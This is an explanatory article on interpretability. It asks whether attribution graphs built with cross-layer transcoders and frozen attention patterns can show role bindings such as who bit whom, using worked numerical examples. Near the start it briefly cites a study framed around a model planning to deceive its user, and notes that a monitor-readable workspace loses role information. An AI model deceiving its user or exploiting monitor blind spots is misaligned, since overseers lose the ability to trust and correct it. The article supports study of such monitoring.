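# Whether attribution graphs recover role bindings when attention patterns are frozen

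## What is role binding, and why can a list of features miss it?

"Dog bites man" and "man bites dog" contain the same three words but describe different events. They differ in role binding, the link between each participant and the part it plays. In the first sentence, the dog is what linguists call the agent, the participant who acts, and the man is the patient, the one acted on. The second sentence exchanges these roles. Two prompts with the same words but exchanged roles form a role-swapped pair. A list of what each prompt mentions (dog, man, biting) is the same for both, so it can't show who bit whom.

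A language model that correctly answers "Who needs a bandage?" after either sentence must represent who bit whom somewhere in its computation. Researchers often summarise such computation in an attribution graph, a diagram of how the concepts active inside the model affected one another and led to one output. The usual method of drawing the graph takes as given which earlier words the model attended to. If the roles are encoded in that attention pattern, the graph can show a dog, a man and a bite but leave out why the model treated the dog as the biter.

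*A Bag of Concepts?* (Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues, 2026) starts from two propositions that consist of the same four concepts. In one, a model is planning to deceive its user, and in the other, the user is planning to deceive the model. A safety monitor would have to tell them apart.

### Features, and what a sum leaves out

While it processes text, a model represents each word or word fragment as a vector, a long list of numbers (5,120 of them in one of the models that Dawlah's team studied). These numbers are the model's activations. Interpretability researchers rarely try to read them one at a time. They look for features: directions in the activations, each of which ideally stands for one concept, such as "dog". Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, write the underlying assumption as

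$$x = \sum_i a_i v_i$$

where $x$ is the activation vector, each $v_i$ is a vector of length one for a single feature, and $a_i$ is the strength of that feature in this piece of text. Most of the $a_i$ are zero. If the feature vectors stand nearly at right angles to one another, multiplying $x$ by $v_i$ gives back roughly $a_i$, and this works even when there are more features than numbers in $x$.

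Sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn to rebuild an activation from a few entries in a large dictionary of vectors, find such features automatically. The transcoders used to build attribution graphs are closely related. Researchers have not agreed on a definition of "feature", and Wattenberg and Viégas use a loose one, a unit of data that is useful for later computation. This definition does not limit a feature to a single word, so "dog as agent" could in principle be one.

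If a made-up vector for the dog is $x = (2, 1, 0)$ and one for the man is $y = (0, 1, 3)$, their sum is $(2, 2, 3)$ in either order. Adding $(1, 0, 1)$ for the biting gives $(3, 2, 4)$ for both headlines, and no later computation can recover who bit whom from $(3, 2, 4)$. In Wattenberg and Viégas's example, a model that simply adds the vectors for two animals represents a duck perched on a capybara the same way as a capybara perched on a duck.

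Fodor and Pylyshyn raised this problem for neural networks in general in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988). They argued that a list of features cannot distinguish "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally" from "John hates Mary and Bill loves Sally", even if the features carry role labels such as "John-agent" and "Mary-patient".

*Formalizing the Binding Problem* (2026) defines a measure of the loss. Let $F$ be the features present in a scene, $O$ the objects that those features make up, and $Z$ the network's internal representation. The conditional binding information $I(O;Z \mid F)$ is the information $Z$ contains about $O$ beyond what $F$ already provides. The same measure can be applied to events. $F$ is identical for the two sentences in a role-swapped pair, so if both are equally likely, $F$ leaves exactly one bit of uncertainty about the roles, and the measure gives how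 much of that bit $Z$ contains.

A plain sum of the participants' vectors doesn't record which participant has which role. But a network can instead use a code such as $Ax + By$, which multiplies each participant's vector by a different matrix before adding, and this generally preserves the roles. So the duck and capybara example shows that a list of features can miss the roles. Whether the lists researchers extract do miss them has to be tested.

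In at least one case, a list of features does miss role binding. Dawlah and colleagues examined the "verbalizable workspace", a small part of a model's activations spanned by directions that each correspond to a word in the vocabulary. Other researchers had proposed that safety monitors could read it. Dawlah and colleagues wrote sentences about a doctor and a nurse, a teacher and a student, and a driver and a passenger, and varied who acted, who came first and the grammatical construction. Then they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes activations as input, to predict a noun's role. With the full activations at the end of the sentence, the probe was right 98 to 99 percent of the time across three models. With the workspace alone, it was right 57 to 59 percent of the time, where guessing gives 50. A random slice of the activations of the same size gave slightly better results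 than the workspace.

The 98 percent accuracy holds only within a pair of nouns. When the team fitted the probe on two of the pairs and tested it on the third, accuracy at the same position fell below chance even with the full activations, which they attributed to the probing set-up. Role information was clearly present, but the probe had not found one general direction for "agent". The experiment also did not directly test the kind of dictionary features that attribution graphs use, which need not correspond to vocabulary words.

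### Three links that go by the name of binding

Role binding in the strict sense concerns agents and patients, which word order alone does not determine. *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?* (Denning, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tests this by making two variants of a base sentence such as "the lawyer saved the author". The passive version, "the author was saved by the lawyer", changes the grammar but keeps the roles, while the swapped version, "the author saved the lawyer", keeps the grammar but changes the roles. A model that tracks meaning should treat the passive version as closer to the base sentence.

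In some languages, the patient can come first without a passive because case endings or particles mark the agent. *ROLECUE* (2026), a test of models that handle both images and text, includes sentences from three such languages, German, Turkish and Japanese. A model that always treats the first noun as the agent gets every patient-first sentence wrong.

Denning's team also chose participants who could equally well do the action to each other. The headline example, "dog bites man", lacks this balance. Dogs bite people far more often than people bite dogs, so a model could get "dog bites man" right from general knowledge without using the grammar, but that approach would fail on "man bites dog".

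Much of the experimental work on binding studies a slightly different problem, how a model links an entity to its attribute. Given "Alice lives in Paris, Bob lives in London", a model has to associate Alice with Paris and Bob with London. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, point out that this problem arises whenever a text involves two or more things of the same kind, and that the solution has to be in the activations. The weights, which are fixed after training, can store the fact that Paris is the capital of France, but they can't store where this Alice lives because that information appears only in the prompt.

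*Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) uses similar sentences, such as "Pete loves jam and Ann loves pie", and defines binding as the model connecting related entities so that it can later retrieve the right one, for example to answer "Who loves pie?" Ann and pie are both in the second clause, so a model can match them by clause number. A role-swapped pair such as "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" lacks this cue because each sentence has both participants in a single clause.

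Multiple-choice questions need another link, between a letter and the text of its option. Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026) call this symbol binding in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*. Their prompts state that an object is white, ask for its colour and offer four lettered options. The model has to pick "white" and produce the letter next to it. Wong and colleagues separated these two steps in two small models by reshuffling the letters and leaving the options in place. Probes could detect the winning option right after the last one was listed, but they could detect its letter only close to the point where the model answers.

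A result about one of these links may not hold for the others. The letter "A" has no meaning of its own and can attach to anything, a city can never be the resident, and a lawyer and an author can each fill either role.

### Where a transformer can hold the link

Most current language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or word fragments). At each token's position, the model keeps a running vector, the residual stream, which starts as a representation of the token. Each layer reads from this vector and adds its result to it. A layer has two parts, an MLP (multilayer perceptron) and attention. The MLP transforms the vector at each position separately, so at the position of "man" it can use only the information already there. Attention moves information from one position to another.

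An attention layer consists of several attention heads that work side by side. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, showed that what a head does falls into two separable halves. One half decides where the head attends. For a head at position $i$ and a possible source at position $j$, it computes an attention score:

$$s_{ij} = x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, x_j$$

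Here $x_i$ and $x_j$ are the residual streams at the two positions, and $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are matrices fixed in training. $W_Q x_i$ is the query, roughly what position $i$ is looking for, and $W_K x_j$ is the key, what position $j$ offers to match it. This half is the QK circuit. (Real models also divide the score by a constant.)

A function called softmax then turns the scores into weights by raising $e$ to the power of each score and dividing by the total, so that the weights are positive and sum to one. For example, if a head's scores for the three words in "dog bites man" are 0, 0 and 2, the weights are about 0.11, 0.11 and 0.79. The weights, $A_{ij}$, are the head's attention pattern.

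The other half, the OV circuit, determines what the head copies from the positions it attends to:

$$h_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j$$

The matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$ (for "value" and "output") are also fixed in training and are the same for every source position. In this formula, only the weight $A_{ij}$ favours "man" over "dog" as a source.

The split between the QK and OV circuits can cause a simple kind of binding failure, which Elhage and colleagues found in very small models. A single head that makes "mind" likelier after "keep … in" and "bay" likelier after "keep … at" must also make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" likelier. The QK circuit connects "keep" with the current word, "in" or "at", and the OV circuit connects "keep" with the possible next words. Neither circuit connects "in" with "mind" in particular, so the head has all the right parts but also pairs them wrongly.

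Dhayalkar (2026), in *Attention as Binding*, proposes reading attention as a form of binding in which keys express the role a token plays, such as subject or object, and values express what fills that role. This interpretation is not backed by measurements, and Dhayalkar lists ways in which real heads depart from it (keys overlap, and many heads do several jobs at once). If it is even roughly right, the dog's role in "dog bites man" has its effect through the attention pattern, and the OV circuit carries only the information that the token is "dog".

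Reading direction also limits where a model can represent roles, because models that generate text from left to right let each position attend only to itself and earlier positions. Two of Denning's examples, "the tiger punched the panther" and "the tiger was punched by the panther", are identical up to and including "tiger", so the activations at "tiger" are identical in every layer. Yet the tiger is the agent in the first sentence and the patient in the second. The activations at "tiger" can encode at most a guess about its role, though in English "agent" is a good guess. The model can first represent the tiger's actual role at the verb, and in the passive sentence the puncher isn't named until after the verb. For the same reason, Denning and colleagues used the full stop to represent the sentence in their left-to-right models.

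Gur-Arieh and colleagues also argue that in "Tim loves tea", no information about the tea can flow back to the position of "Tim". To answer "Who loves tea?", a model has to go to "tea", or to a later position, and get from there to Tim, because it cannot search for a name already marked with "tea".

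## How is an attribution graph computed, and why is attention frozen?

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) set out the standard method for computing attribution graphs and applied it to an 18-layer research model and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They first train a sparse, readable substitute for the model's MLP layers, which takes a lot of compute but happens only once per model. Then, for each prompt they want to explain, they work out how strongly the active features affected one another and the output. They use the model's own attention patterns unchanged, without building a substitute for attention.

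### A sparse substitute for the MLPs

The substitute is a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), which has a large set of features at every layer. A feature reads the residual stream at its own layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and of every later one. At a single token position, let $x^\ell$ be the residual stream at layer $\ell$. The activations of that layer's features are

$$a^\ell = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{enc}^\ell\, x^\ell)$$

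Each row of $W_{enc}^\ell$ belongs to one feature and is its encoder vector. Multiplying this vector by $x^\ell$ gives a single number, the feature's input. JumpReLU leaves the input unchanged if it is above the feature's threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. The CLT then approximates the real MLP output, $y^\ell$, by adding up what the features of this layer and all earlier layers write there:

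$$\hat{y}^\ell = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

The columns of $W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}$ are decoder vectors, and a feature has a separate one for each layer it writes to.

Training minimises the sum of two losses. The first measures how far the approximation is from the real MLP outputs:

$$L_{MSE} = \sum_{\ell} \lVert \hat{y}^\ell - y^\ell \rVert^2$$

The second penalises activity:

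$$L_{sparsity} = \lambda \sum_{\ell} \sum_{i} \tanh\left(c\, \lVert W_{dec,i}^\ell \rVert\, a_i^\ell\right)$$

Here $i$ runs over the features of a layer, $W_{dec,i}^\ell$ is all of feature $i$'s decoder vectors joined end to end, and $\lambda$ and $c$ are constants the researchers choose. Because tanh starts at 0 and levels off at 1, a feature adds nothing to the penalty when it is off and a nearly fixed amount once it is clearly on. The penalty is therefore roughly proportional to the number of active features. Without the factor $\lVert W_{dec,i}^\ell \rVert$, training could reduce the penalty by shrinking the activations and enlarging the decoder vectors to match.

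The largest CLT for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, with an average of about 88 active per token, and a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5 percent. The largest for Haiku had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token, and an error of 21.7 percent.

Ameisen and colleagues replace every MLP with the CLT and call the result the replacement model. It still computes attention normally, with nothing frozen yet. They tested it on text where the original 18-layer model predicted the next token correctly but with less than 80 percent confidence, to exclude trivial cases. The replacement model's top prediction matched the original's half the time. Small errors in early layers change the inputs to later layers, so errors accumulate. With agreement this low, the replacement model is a poor stand-in for the original when explaining a particular answer.

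### Making the substitute exact on one prompt

A second version, the local replacement model, corrects the transcoders' errors but is valid for only one prompt. To build it, Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, run the original model on the prompt and record the difference between each MLP's real output and the transcoder's approximation, at every layer and position. They add these differences back as constants, called error terms, to cancel the transcoder's mistakes. They then fix the attention patterns at the values recorded on this prompt. They also fix the divisor used in normalization, a step in which the model divides the residual stream by a measure of its size before each layer reads it.

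On this prompt, the resulting model has exactly the same activations and output as the original. This match is guaranteed by construction, so it isn't evidence that the two models compute the answer in the same way. Ameisen and colleagues compare the resulting model to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point but may differ from it elsewhere. To test whether the mechanisms agree, they have to perturb both models and compare the effects.

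### Nodes and edges

The attribution graph is a map of the local replacement model. One of Ameisen's examples is the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the 18-layer model completes with "DAG". The graph has four types of node:

- embedding nodes, one for each token of the prompt, such as "Digital";
- feature nodes, one for each feature active at each position, such as a feature for the word "digital" or, at the end of the prompt, one that promotes saying something beginning with D;
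- error nodes, which hold the error terms;
- output nodes, which stand for likely next tokens, here "DAG". Their values are logits, the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities.

Embedding and error nodes have no incoming edges. Embeddings are where the computation starts. Error nodes affect later nodes, but the graph can't explain where they came from.

An edge from a source node $s$ to a target node $t$ gives the direct effect of one on the other. For two features, its weight is

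$$E_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the source's activation on this prompt and $w_{s \to t}$ is a virtual weight, the amount by which the target's input rises for each unit of source activation. "Direct" means that the effect passes through no other feature. It can travel along the residual stream at one position, or through attention heads to another.

The simplest case with attention has one head between source and target. Let the source be at position $j$ with decoder vector $d_s$, and the target at position $i$ with encoder vector $e_t$. Leaving out the normalization constants, the edge is

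$$E_{s \to t} = a_s\, A_{ij}\; e_t^\top W_O W_V\, d_s$$

The edge formula includes the head's full OV circuit, $W_O W_V$, but not its QK circuit. The attention weight $A_{ij}$ is a fixed number taken from the original run. Suppose a head at a later position attends to "dog bites man" as in the earlier example, with weights of 0.11 on "dog", 0.11 on "bites" and 0.79 on "man". If a dog feature and a man feature both have activation 2, and $e_t^\top W_O W_V d_s$ is 5 for both, their edges are $2 \times 0.11 \times 5 = 1.1$ and $2 \times 0.79 \times 5 = 7.9$.

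In a deep model there are many routes from source to target. At each layer, information either stays at its position, which leaves it unchanged, or passes through a head, which multiplies it by that head's $A_{ij} W_O W_V$. Multiplying the steps along a route gives the effect of that route, and adding up all routes gives a matrix $J$. A CLT feature also writes at several layers, so the full formula adds those up too:

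$$E_{s \to t} = a_s \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} e_t^\top\, J^{\ell}\, d_s^{\ell}$$

where $\ell_s$ and $\ell_t$ are the layers of the two features, $d_s^\ell$ is what the source writes at layer $\ell$, and $J^\ell$ collects the routes from there to the target.

These edges add up to exactly the target's input. The input is $e_t^\top x_i$, and the residual stream $x_i$ is a sum of the token's embedding, the MLP outputs so far and the attention outputs so far. Each MLP output is a sum of decoder vectors, scaled by their activations, plus an error term. Each attention output is a sum of residual streams at other positions, multiplied by constants, and those residual streams break up in the same way. Carrying on until no attention output is left turns $x_i$ into a long sum with terms from embeddings, features and errors only. Multiplying every term by $e_t$ and grouping the terms by node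 gives

$$e_t^\top x_i = \sum_s E_{s \to t}$$

with one edge per earlier node. In the example, if nothing else reaches the target, its input is $1.1 + 7.9 = 9.0$. If the threshold is 5, the feature is active with strength 9.0, of which the man feature accounts for 7.9.

Hanna and Ameisen compute the weights of all edges into a target with one backward pass, the procedure that computes gradients in training, without listing the routes. They start the pass by placing the target's encoder vector at its input, and they treat attention patterns, normalization and feature activations as constants. Repeating this for the 7,500 most influential features takes seconds for a model with 0.6 billion parameters and a minute or two for one with 14 billion.

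### What freezing buys, and what it drops

The derivation works only because $A_{ij}$ is held constant. In the running model, $A_{ij}$ depends on the query at $i$ and the keys at every position the head can attend to, through a product and then a softmax. A feature that contributes to a key and a feature that contributes to the query therefore have a joint effect that neither has alone, and there is no single correct way to divide it between them. Fixing the attention pattern removes this problem. Hanna and Ameisen stress that the resulting effects are exact, given the attention patterns and normalization, whereas other methods of tracing features only approximate them.

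Freezing attention goes back to the 2021 work on transformer circuits by Elhage and colleagues, who called it the "freezing attention patterns trick". They imagined running a model twice, saving the attention patterns from the first run and using them in the second. In the small models they studied, which had no MLPs, this makes the output scores in the second run a linear function of the input tokens. Understanding a transformer then divides into explaining its behaviour given the patterns and explaining the patterns themselves. Elhage and colleagues worked on both. Jacob Dunefsky and colleagues later used the same trick to trace transcoder features, and Ameisen and colleagues extended that calculation to CLTs. The graphs Ameisen and colleagues compute explain only the model's behaviour given the patterns. They chose case studies in which attention wasn't central, and report that on many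 other prompts the graphs were "essentially useless".

Freezing leaves out two things. One is any effect a feature has by changing where a head attends. In the numerical example, according to the graph, removing the dog feature would lower the target's input from 9.0 to 7.9, leaving it active. But suppose an earlier head had copied information about the dog to the position of "man", and this raised the later head's score for "man" from 0 to 2. Without the dog feature, all three scores would be 0 and each word would get a third of the attention. The target's input would then be about 3.3, which is below its threshold. The dog feature's edge would account for only 1.1 of the total drop of about 5.7.

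In the acronym graph, the word "National" has hardly any influence on the output, although the prompt's "(N" makes sense only because of it. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that "National" mainly contributed to the attention patterns, but their method can't confirm this.

Elhage and colleagues' analysis explains why an attribution graph still captures some combinations of heads when attention is frozen but misses others. If one head copies information to a position and a second head copies it onward, the pair behaves like a single "virtual" head, and multiplying the two gives the combined effect. If the first head instead changes the second head's query or key, it changes the second head's attention pattern, and no single virtual head can replace the pair. The edge formula includes the first kind of combination and drops the second. So when one head marks "man" as the object and a later head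 uses that mark to find "man", the graph can show the later head's copying but not how the mark led it to attend to "man".

The graph also omits which attention heads carried each edge, because an edge is a sum over all routes. Across ten layers with twelve heads each, information can pass from one word to a later one through any of 120 single heads, or through 6,480 chains of two heads that stop at one particular word in between. Contributions with opposite signs can cancel, so a weak edge may hide two strong, opposing heads. To explain why the model attended to "man", a researcher would first have to find the responsible heads by other means.

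Freezing attention also limits the experiments used to check the graphs. Ameisen and colleagues suppress a feature in the original model, with attention patterns held at their original values, and see whether later features and the output change as the graph predicts. They acknowledge that holding the patterns fixed nearly guarantees success for a direct edge, so the informative test is whether effects two or more steps away also match. Across 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the first. This is good evidence for the part of the computation that the graph covers, but the experiments cannot test effects that run through attention patterns because they hold those patterns fixed.

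Even with attention frozen in both models, the local replacement model does not respond to a perturbation exactly as the original model does. One layer after the perturbation, the changes in the two models have a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means they point in the same direction. The differences grow considerably over later layers.

### Pruning

A full graph is unreadable. With around a hundred active features per token, even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues therefore keep only the parts that matter most for the output. They take the absolute value of every edge and rescale the edges into each node so that they sum to one. If $N$ is the resulting table of weights, the table of total influence along paths of any length is

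$$B = N + N^2 + N^3 + \cdots = (I - N)^{-1} - I$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix, $N$ covers paths of one step, $N^2$ covers paths of two, and so on. They rank nodes by their total influence on the output and keep the top ones that together account for 80 percent of it. A similar ranking of the remaining edges keeps 98 percent. This usually leaves about a tenth of the nodes and one five-hundredth of the edges.

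The thresholds are a matter of judgement, as the researchers say. For another acronym prompt, a threshold of 95 percent left 236 nodes, the usual 80 percent left 55, and 70 percent left 27.

Pruning adds to the effect of freezing because it ranks features using only edges computed with attention frozen. A feature that affects the output by changing where a head attends can have tiny edges, in which case pruning removes it from the finished graph.

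### Completeness and replacement scores

Two scores describe how much of a graph consists of features and how much of error nodes. *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives definitions of both. The completeness score is the average fraction of each node's incoming influence that comes from nodes other than errors, with more weight given to nodes that matter more for the output. The replacement score is stricter, since it is the fraction of the influence on the output that can be traced back to the prompt without passing through an error node.

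If every node gets 80 percent of its input from non-error nodes, completeness is 0.8. If every path from prompt to output also has three steps, only $0.8^3$, or about half, of the influence on the output traces back to the prompt. Longer paths therefore lower the replacement score even when completeness stays the same.

Cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) get higher replacement scores than per-layer transcoders, which have a separate dictionary for each MLP and write only to that layer. On the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the 18-layer model completes with "telephone", Ameisen and colleagues' 10-million-feature CLT had a completeness of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. Per-layer transcoders of the same total size had nearly the same completeness, 0.78, but a replacement score of only 0.37. Path length probably explains much of the gap. On a different prompt, about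 capital cities, the average path was 2.3 steps with the CLT and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders. Raising 0.80 and 0.78 to those powers gives about 0.60 and 0.40, close to the measured scores. This is only a rough check because the path lengths and the scores come from different prompts.

Shorter paths can misdescribe the model's computation. On the capital-city prompt, the per-layer graph contained a seven-step chain of Copenhagen features, each passing the concept to the next layer. The CLT merged them into features at layer 1. The merged version is easier to read, but it is inaccurate if the model really does reinforce "Copenhagen" layer by layer.

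Neither score measures how well the graph explains attention patterns. Error nodes represent the part of the MLP outputs that the transcoder fails to reproduce, but no node represents unexplained attention, because the patterns enter the edges as constants. A graph could therefore score a perfect 1.0 on both and contain no information about why any head attended where it did.

### Transcoders since 2025

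Soon after *Circuit Tracing*, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations repeated the comparison between CLTs and per-layer transcoders on two small open models, GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B. CLTs again had better replacement scores, even against per-layer transcoders with as many parameters. In many cases, though, there were still too many error nodes to trace the important circuits. A more accurate replacement model also did not always give a better graph. Further training brought one transcoder-based model's predictions closer to GPT-2's but lowered its replacement score from 0.723 to 0.705.

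Work from 2026 has reduced the compute needed to train CLTs and extended them to larger open models. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) presents software that trained a CLT for Llama-3.2-1B in 17 hours on one machine with eight GPUs. Zhuo's team trained a CLT for Qwen3-8B-Base, a 36-layer model. The usual training method controls the number of active features only indirectly, through the sparsity penalty, whereas theirs activates exactly 360 features per token and lets training determine how they are spread over the layers.

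| Source | Model | Transcoder | Replacement | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ameisen and colleagues | 18-layer research model | per-layer, 10 million features | 0.37 | 0.78 |
| Ameisen and colleagues | 18-layer research model | CLT, 10 million features | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| Draye and colleagues | GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B | CLT | about 0.8 | about 0.95 |
| Zhuo and colleagues | Qwen3-8B-Base | CLT, usual recipe | 0.589 | 0.897 |
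| Zhuo and colleagues | Qwen3-8B-Base | CLT, fixed number of active features | 0.617 | 0.902 |

The rows can't be read as a ranking because Ameisen's scores are for a single prompt, Zhuo's are averages over 100, and the models differ greatly in size. The comparison within Zhuo's experiment is fair, and it shows a modest gain with 20 percent fewer active features than the usual recipe. Zhuo's best CLT still left 27 percent of the variance in the MLP outputs unexplained. The unexplained share was highest in the middle layers. It exceeded 40 percent in layers 15 to 19 when each layer had the same number of active features, and letting training move features to those layers lowered it by less than two points. Draye and colleagues list frozen attention among the limitations of their software, and a better transcoder does not remove this limitation.

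There is also some doubt about what the features are. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, examined 13 openly available transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. Many features were close copies of a single neuron in the original MLP, and in late layers these copies accounted for about half of all feature activity or more. The other features didn't match the MLP's local behaviour well and varied between training runs. For one layer of Gemma 3 4B, about 9,800 features in a dictionary of 32,000 had a close match in a second run, and some 7,600 of those were neuron copies. The non-neuron features can't be discarded, because they represent many interpretable concepts that single neurons miss. But a feature such as "dog as agent", if it isn't a neuron copy, could appear in a graph made with one transcoder and be missing from a graph of the same prompt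 made with another.

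## What would the graphs of two role-swapped sentences show?

Someone who claims that an attribution graph recovers a role binding could mean any of four things:

- The graphs of two role-swapped prompts differ from each other.
- Each graph shows which noun fills the role, for instance by tracing the answer "man" back to the word "man" in the prompt.
- Each graph shows why the model chose that noun over the other one.
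- The graph of one prompt predicts what the model would answer if the two participants exchanged roles.

The graphs of two role-swapped prompts almost always differ, but this is very little evidence of role binding. Every feature node belongs to one token position, so a dog feature at the second word and a dog feature at the fifth are separate nodes. "The dog bit the man" and "The man bit the dog" have different words at those positions, so their graphs would differ even for a model that ignored word order. Simplifying the graphs can remove this difference. Ameisen and colleagues merge related nodes by hand into "supernodes", so that, for example, three features for the word "digital" become one box. If the boxes are labelled only "dog", "man" and "bite", the two diagrams have the same boxes and can differ only in their arrows.

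Tracing the answer back to a noun is more informative, but the output node of a graph is whatever the model answered. If the model wrongly answers "dog", its graph leads back just as clearly to the word "dog", so the graph shows where the answer came from but not whether the model worked out the roles.

To explain the choice, a graph would need a node for whatever in the model marked "man" as the one bitten, and an edge for that node's effect on the choice. Graphs with frozen attention have no such edge.

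Prediction is the most useful of the four for testing a graph, because researchers can swap the roles inside the model and compare its new answer with the one predicted from the graph.

### A worked example

A competent model completes the prompt "The dog bit the man. The one who was bitten was the" with "man". Suppose one attention head, attending from the final "the", finds the answer. The numbers that follow are invented to show the arithmetic.

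Five features matter, each with an activation of 1. "Dog" has a "dog" feature and a "noun before the verb" feature. "Man" has a "man" feature and a "noun after the verb" feature. The final "the" has a "query for the one bitten, active clause" feature.

The head's QK circuit gives a score of 4 when the query has the "asks for the one bitten, active clause" feature and the key has the "noun after the verb" feature. Every other pair scores 0. If only the two nouns compete for attention, the softmax gives

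$$A_{\text{man}} = \frac{e^4}{e^4 + e^0} \approx 0.982, \qquad A_{\text{dog}} = \frac{e^0}{e^4 + e^0} \approx 0.018$$

The OV circuit copies only the noun's identity. A "man" feature with activation 1 would add 10 to the logit of "man" if it received all the attention, and a "dog" feature would do the same for "dog". The two position features add nothing to either logit. The question feature is already at the final position, so it could affect the output without attention, but suppose it favours neither noun.

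Each edge is the source's activation times the frozen attention weight times the effect of the OV circuit. The edge from "man" is therefore $1 \times 0.982 \times 10 = 9.82$, and the edge from "noun after the verb" is $1 \times 0.982 \times 0 = 0$. The same calculation applies to the swapped prompt, "The man bit the dog. The one who was bitten was the", where "dog" comes after the verb and gets 0.982 of the attention.

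| Source feature | Edge when the dog bit the man | Edge when the man bit the dog |
|---|---|---|
| "man" | 9.82, to the output "man" | 0.18, to the output "man" |
| "dog" | 0.18, to the output "dog" | 9.82, to the output "dog" |
| "noun after the verb" | 0 | 0 |
| "noun before the verb" | 0 | 0 |
| "asks for the one bitten, active clause" | 0 | 0 |

The two graphs differ, and each traces the correct answer to the correct noun. But the features that made the head attend to that noun have no edges to the answer, so pruning would delete them and leave a graph that shows the input "man" causing the output "man".

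The zeros don't depend on the score of 4, because the OV circuit multiplies the position features by zero whatever the attention weight. They also aren't specific to Anthropic's software. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025) describes existing methods for tracing circuits of sparse features as treating attention as a constant. The graphs in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026), which use cross-layer transcoders to study how probes get their signal, still hold attention constant.

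Simply unfreezing attention and taking a gradient would give a misleading number. A gradient measures how much the output changes when a feature changes by a tiny amount. With 98.2 percent of the attention already on "man", slightly strengthening the "noun after the verb" feature can hardly raise that share. The gap between the two logits is $20A_{\text{man}} - 10$, or about 9.6. Removing the feature would bring the gap down to zero, but the gradient's estimate of the feature's effect is only about 1.4. If the score were 8, the gap would be even larger, yet the estimate would shrink to 0.05.

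This problem is known as gradient saturation, and Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas (2025), in *Emergence and Localisation of Semantic Role Circuits in LLMs*, chose their method partly to avoid it. They average the gradient over five steps from one prompt's activations to another's. In the example, averaging over five steps from no "noun after the verb" feature to the full feature gives about 7.8, much closer to 9.6. But the nodes in their circuits are whole attention heads and MLPs, so their method could find that an earlier layer affects where this head attends, but not that the layer supplies a "noun after the verb" feature.

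### Exchanging the position features

Suppose a researcher swaps the two position features in the original prompt but keeps the words the same, so that "dog" gets the "noun after the verb" feature and "man" gets the "noun before the verb" feature. The head's score becomes 4 for "dog" and 0 for "man", so its attention moves to "dog". The logits become 9.82 for "dog" and 0.18 for "man", and the model answers "dog".

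The frozen graph predicts no change because both position features have zero edges, so moving them alters none of the sums that make up the output. The standard check also holds attention patterns fixed, so the original model would still answer "man" and the check would not reveal the mistake.

Frozen attention does predict the effect of exchanging the nouns' identities, which turns "The dog bit the man" into "The man bit the dog". If the researcher puts the "dog" feature on the fifth word and the "man" feature on the second, and leaves the position features in place, the frozen weight of 0.982 applies to "dog". The local replacement model then gives "dog" a logit of 9.82, which is correct. The graph itself would need an extra node, because it includes only features that were active on the original prompt. The prediction works because the head attends to the second noun in both sentences,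 and only the content of that noun changes.

The prediction fails when the roles change but the nouns keep their order, as in "The dog was bitten by the man". A model that processes the passive correctly has to attend to "dog" in this sentence, but the pattern frozen from the active sentence still gives more weight to the second noun. Whether a graph "predicts the output if the roles are exchanged" therefore depends on how the researcher exchanges them.

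The result also depends on whether the researcher exchanges features or removes them. Without the "noun after the verb" feature, both scores are 0 and each noun gets half the attention. Both logits are then 5, so the two answers are equally likely. Removal shows that the feature matters, but only the exchange shows that it directs the head to one noun rather than the other. The choice of intervention can also matter a great deal in real models. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) compares two ways of disabling the same neurons, setting them to zero and resampling their activations, and reports that the results disagree completely.

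### How close real heads come to the example

In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) trained single attention heads on almost the same task. Each head received 16 items, each with one of ten labels and two hidden codes. A final "selector" vector contained one item's codes, in a different form, but not its label. The head had to find the item with the matching codes and copy its label. The codes correspond to the position features in the worked example, and the label to the noun.

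Lee and colleagues found the directions that held each code by comparing the average over queries and keys that matched on that code with the average over those that didn't. They then swapped both codes between the right item and a random other item. All the attention moved to the other item, whereas swapping the same number of random directions had a much smaller effect.

The method also worked, less completely, in Llama 3.1 8B, an openly available language model. The prompts described nine objects in lettered boxes and asked which box held one of them. Some heads attended to the right box based on two kinds of information, the order in which the objects appeared and the identity of the object in question. Exchanging either kind between the keys of two boxes moved part of the attention, and exchanging both moved most of it. Lee and colleagues measured where the heads attended, not what the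 model answered. The task also links an object to its box, not an agent to a patient.

*Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024) finds a direction in the activations that encodes the order of entities and attributes in the prompt. Changing the activations along this direction makes models swap the binding and give a different attribute for the same entity.

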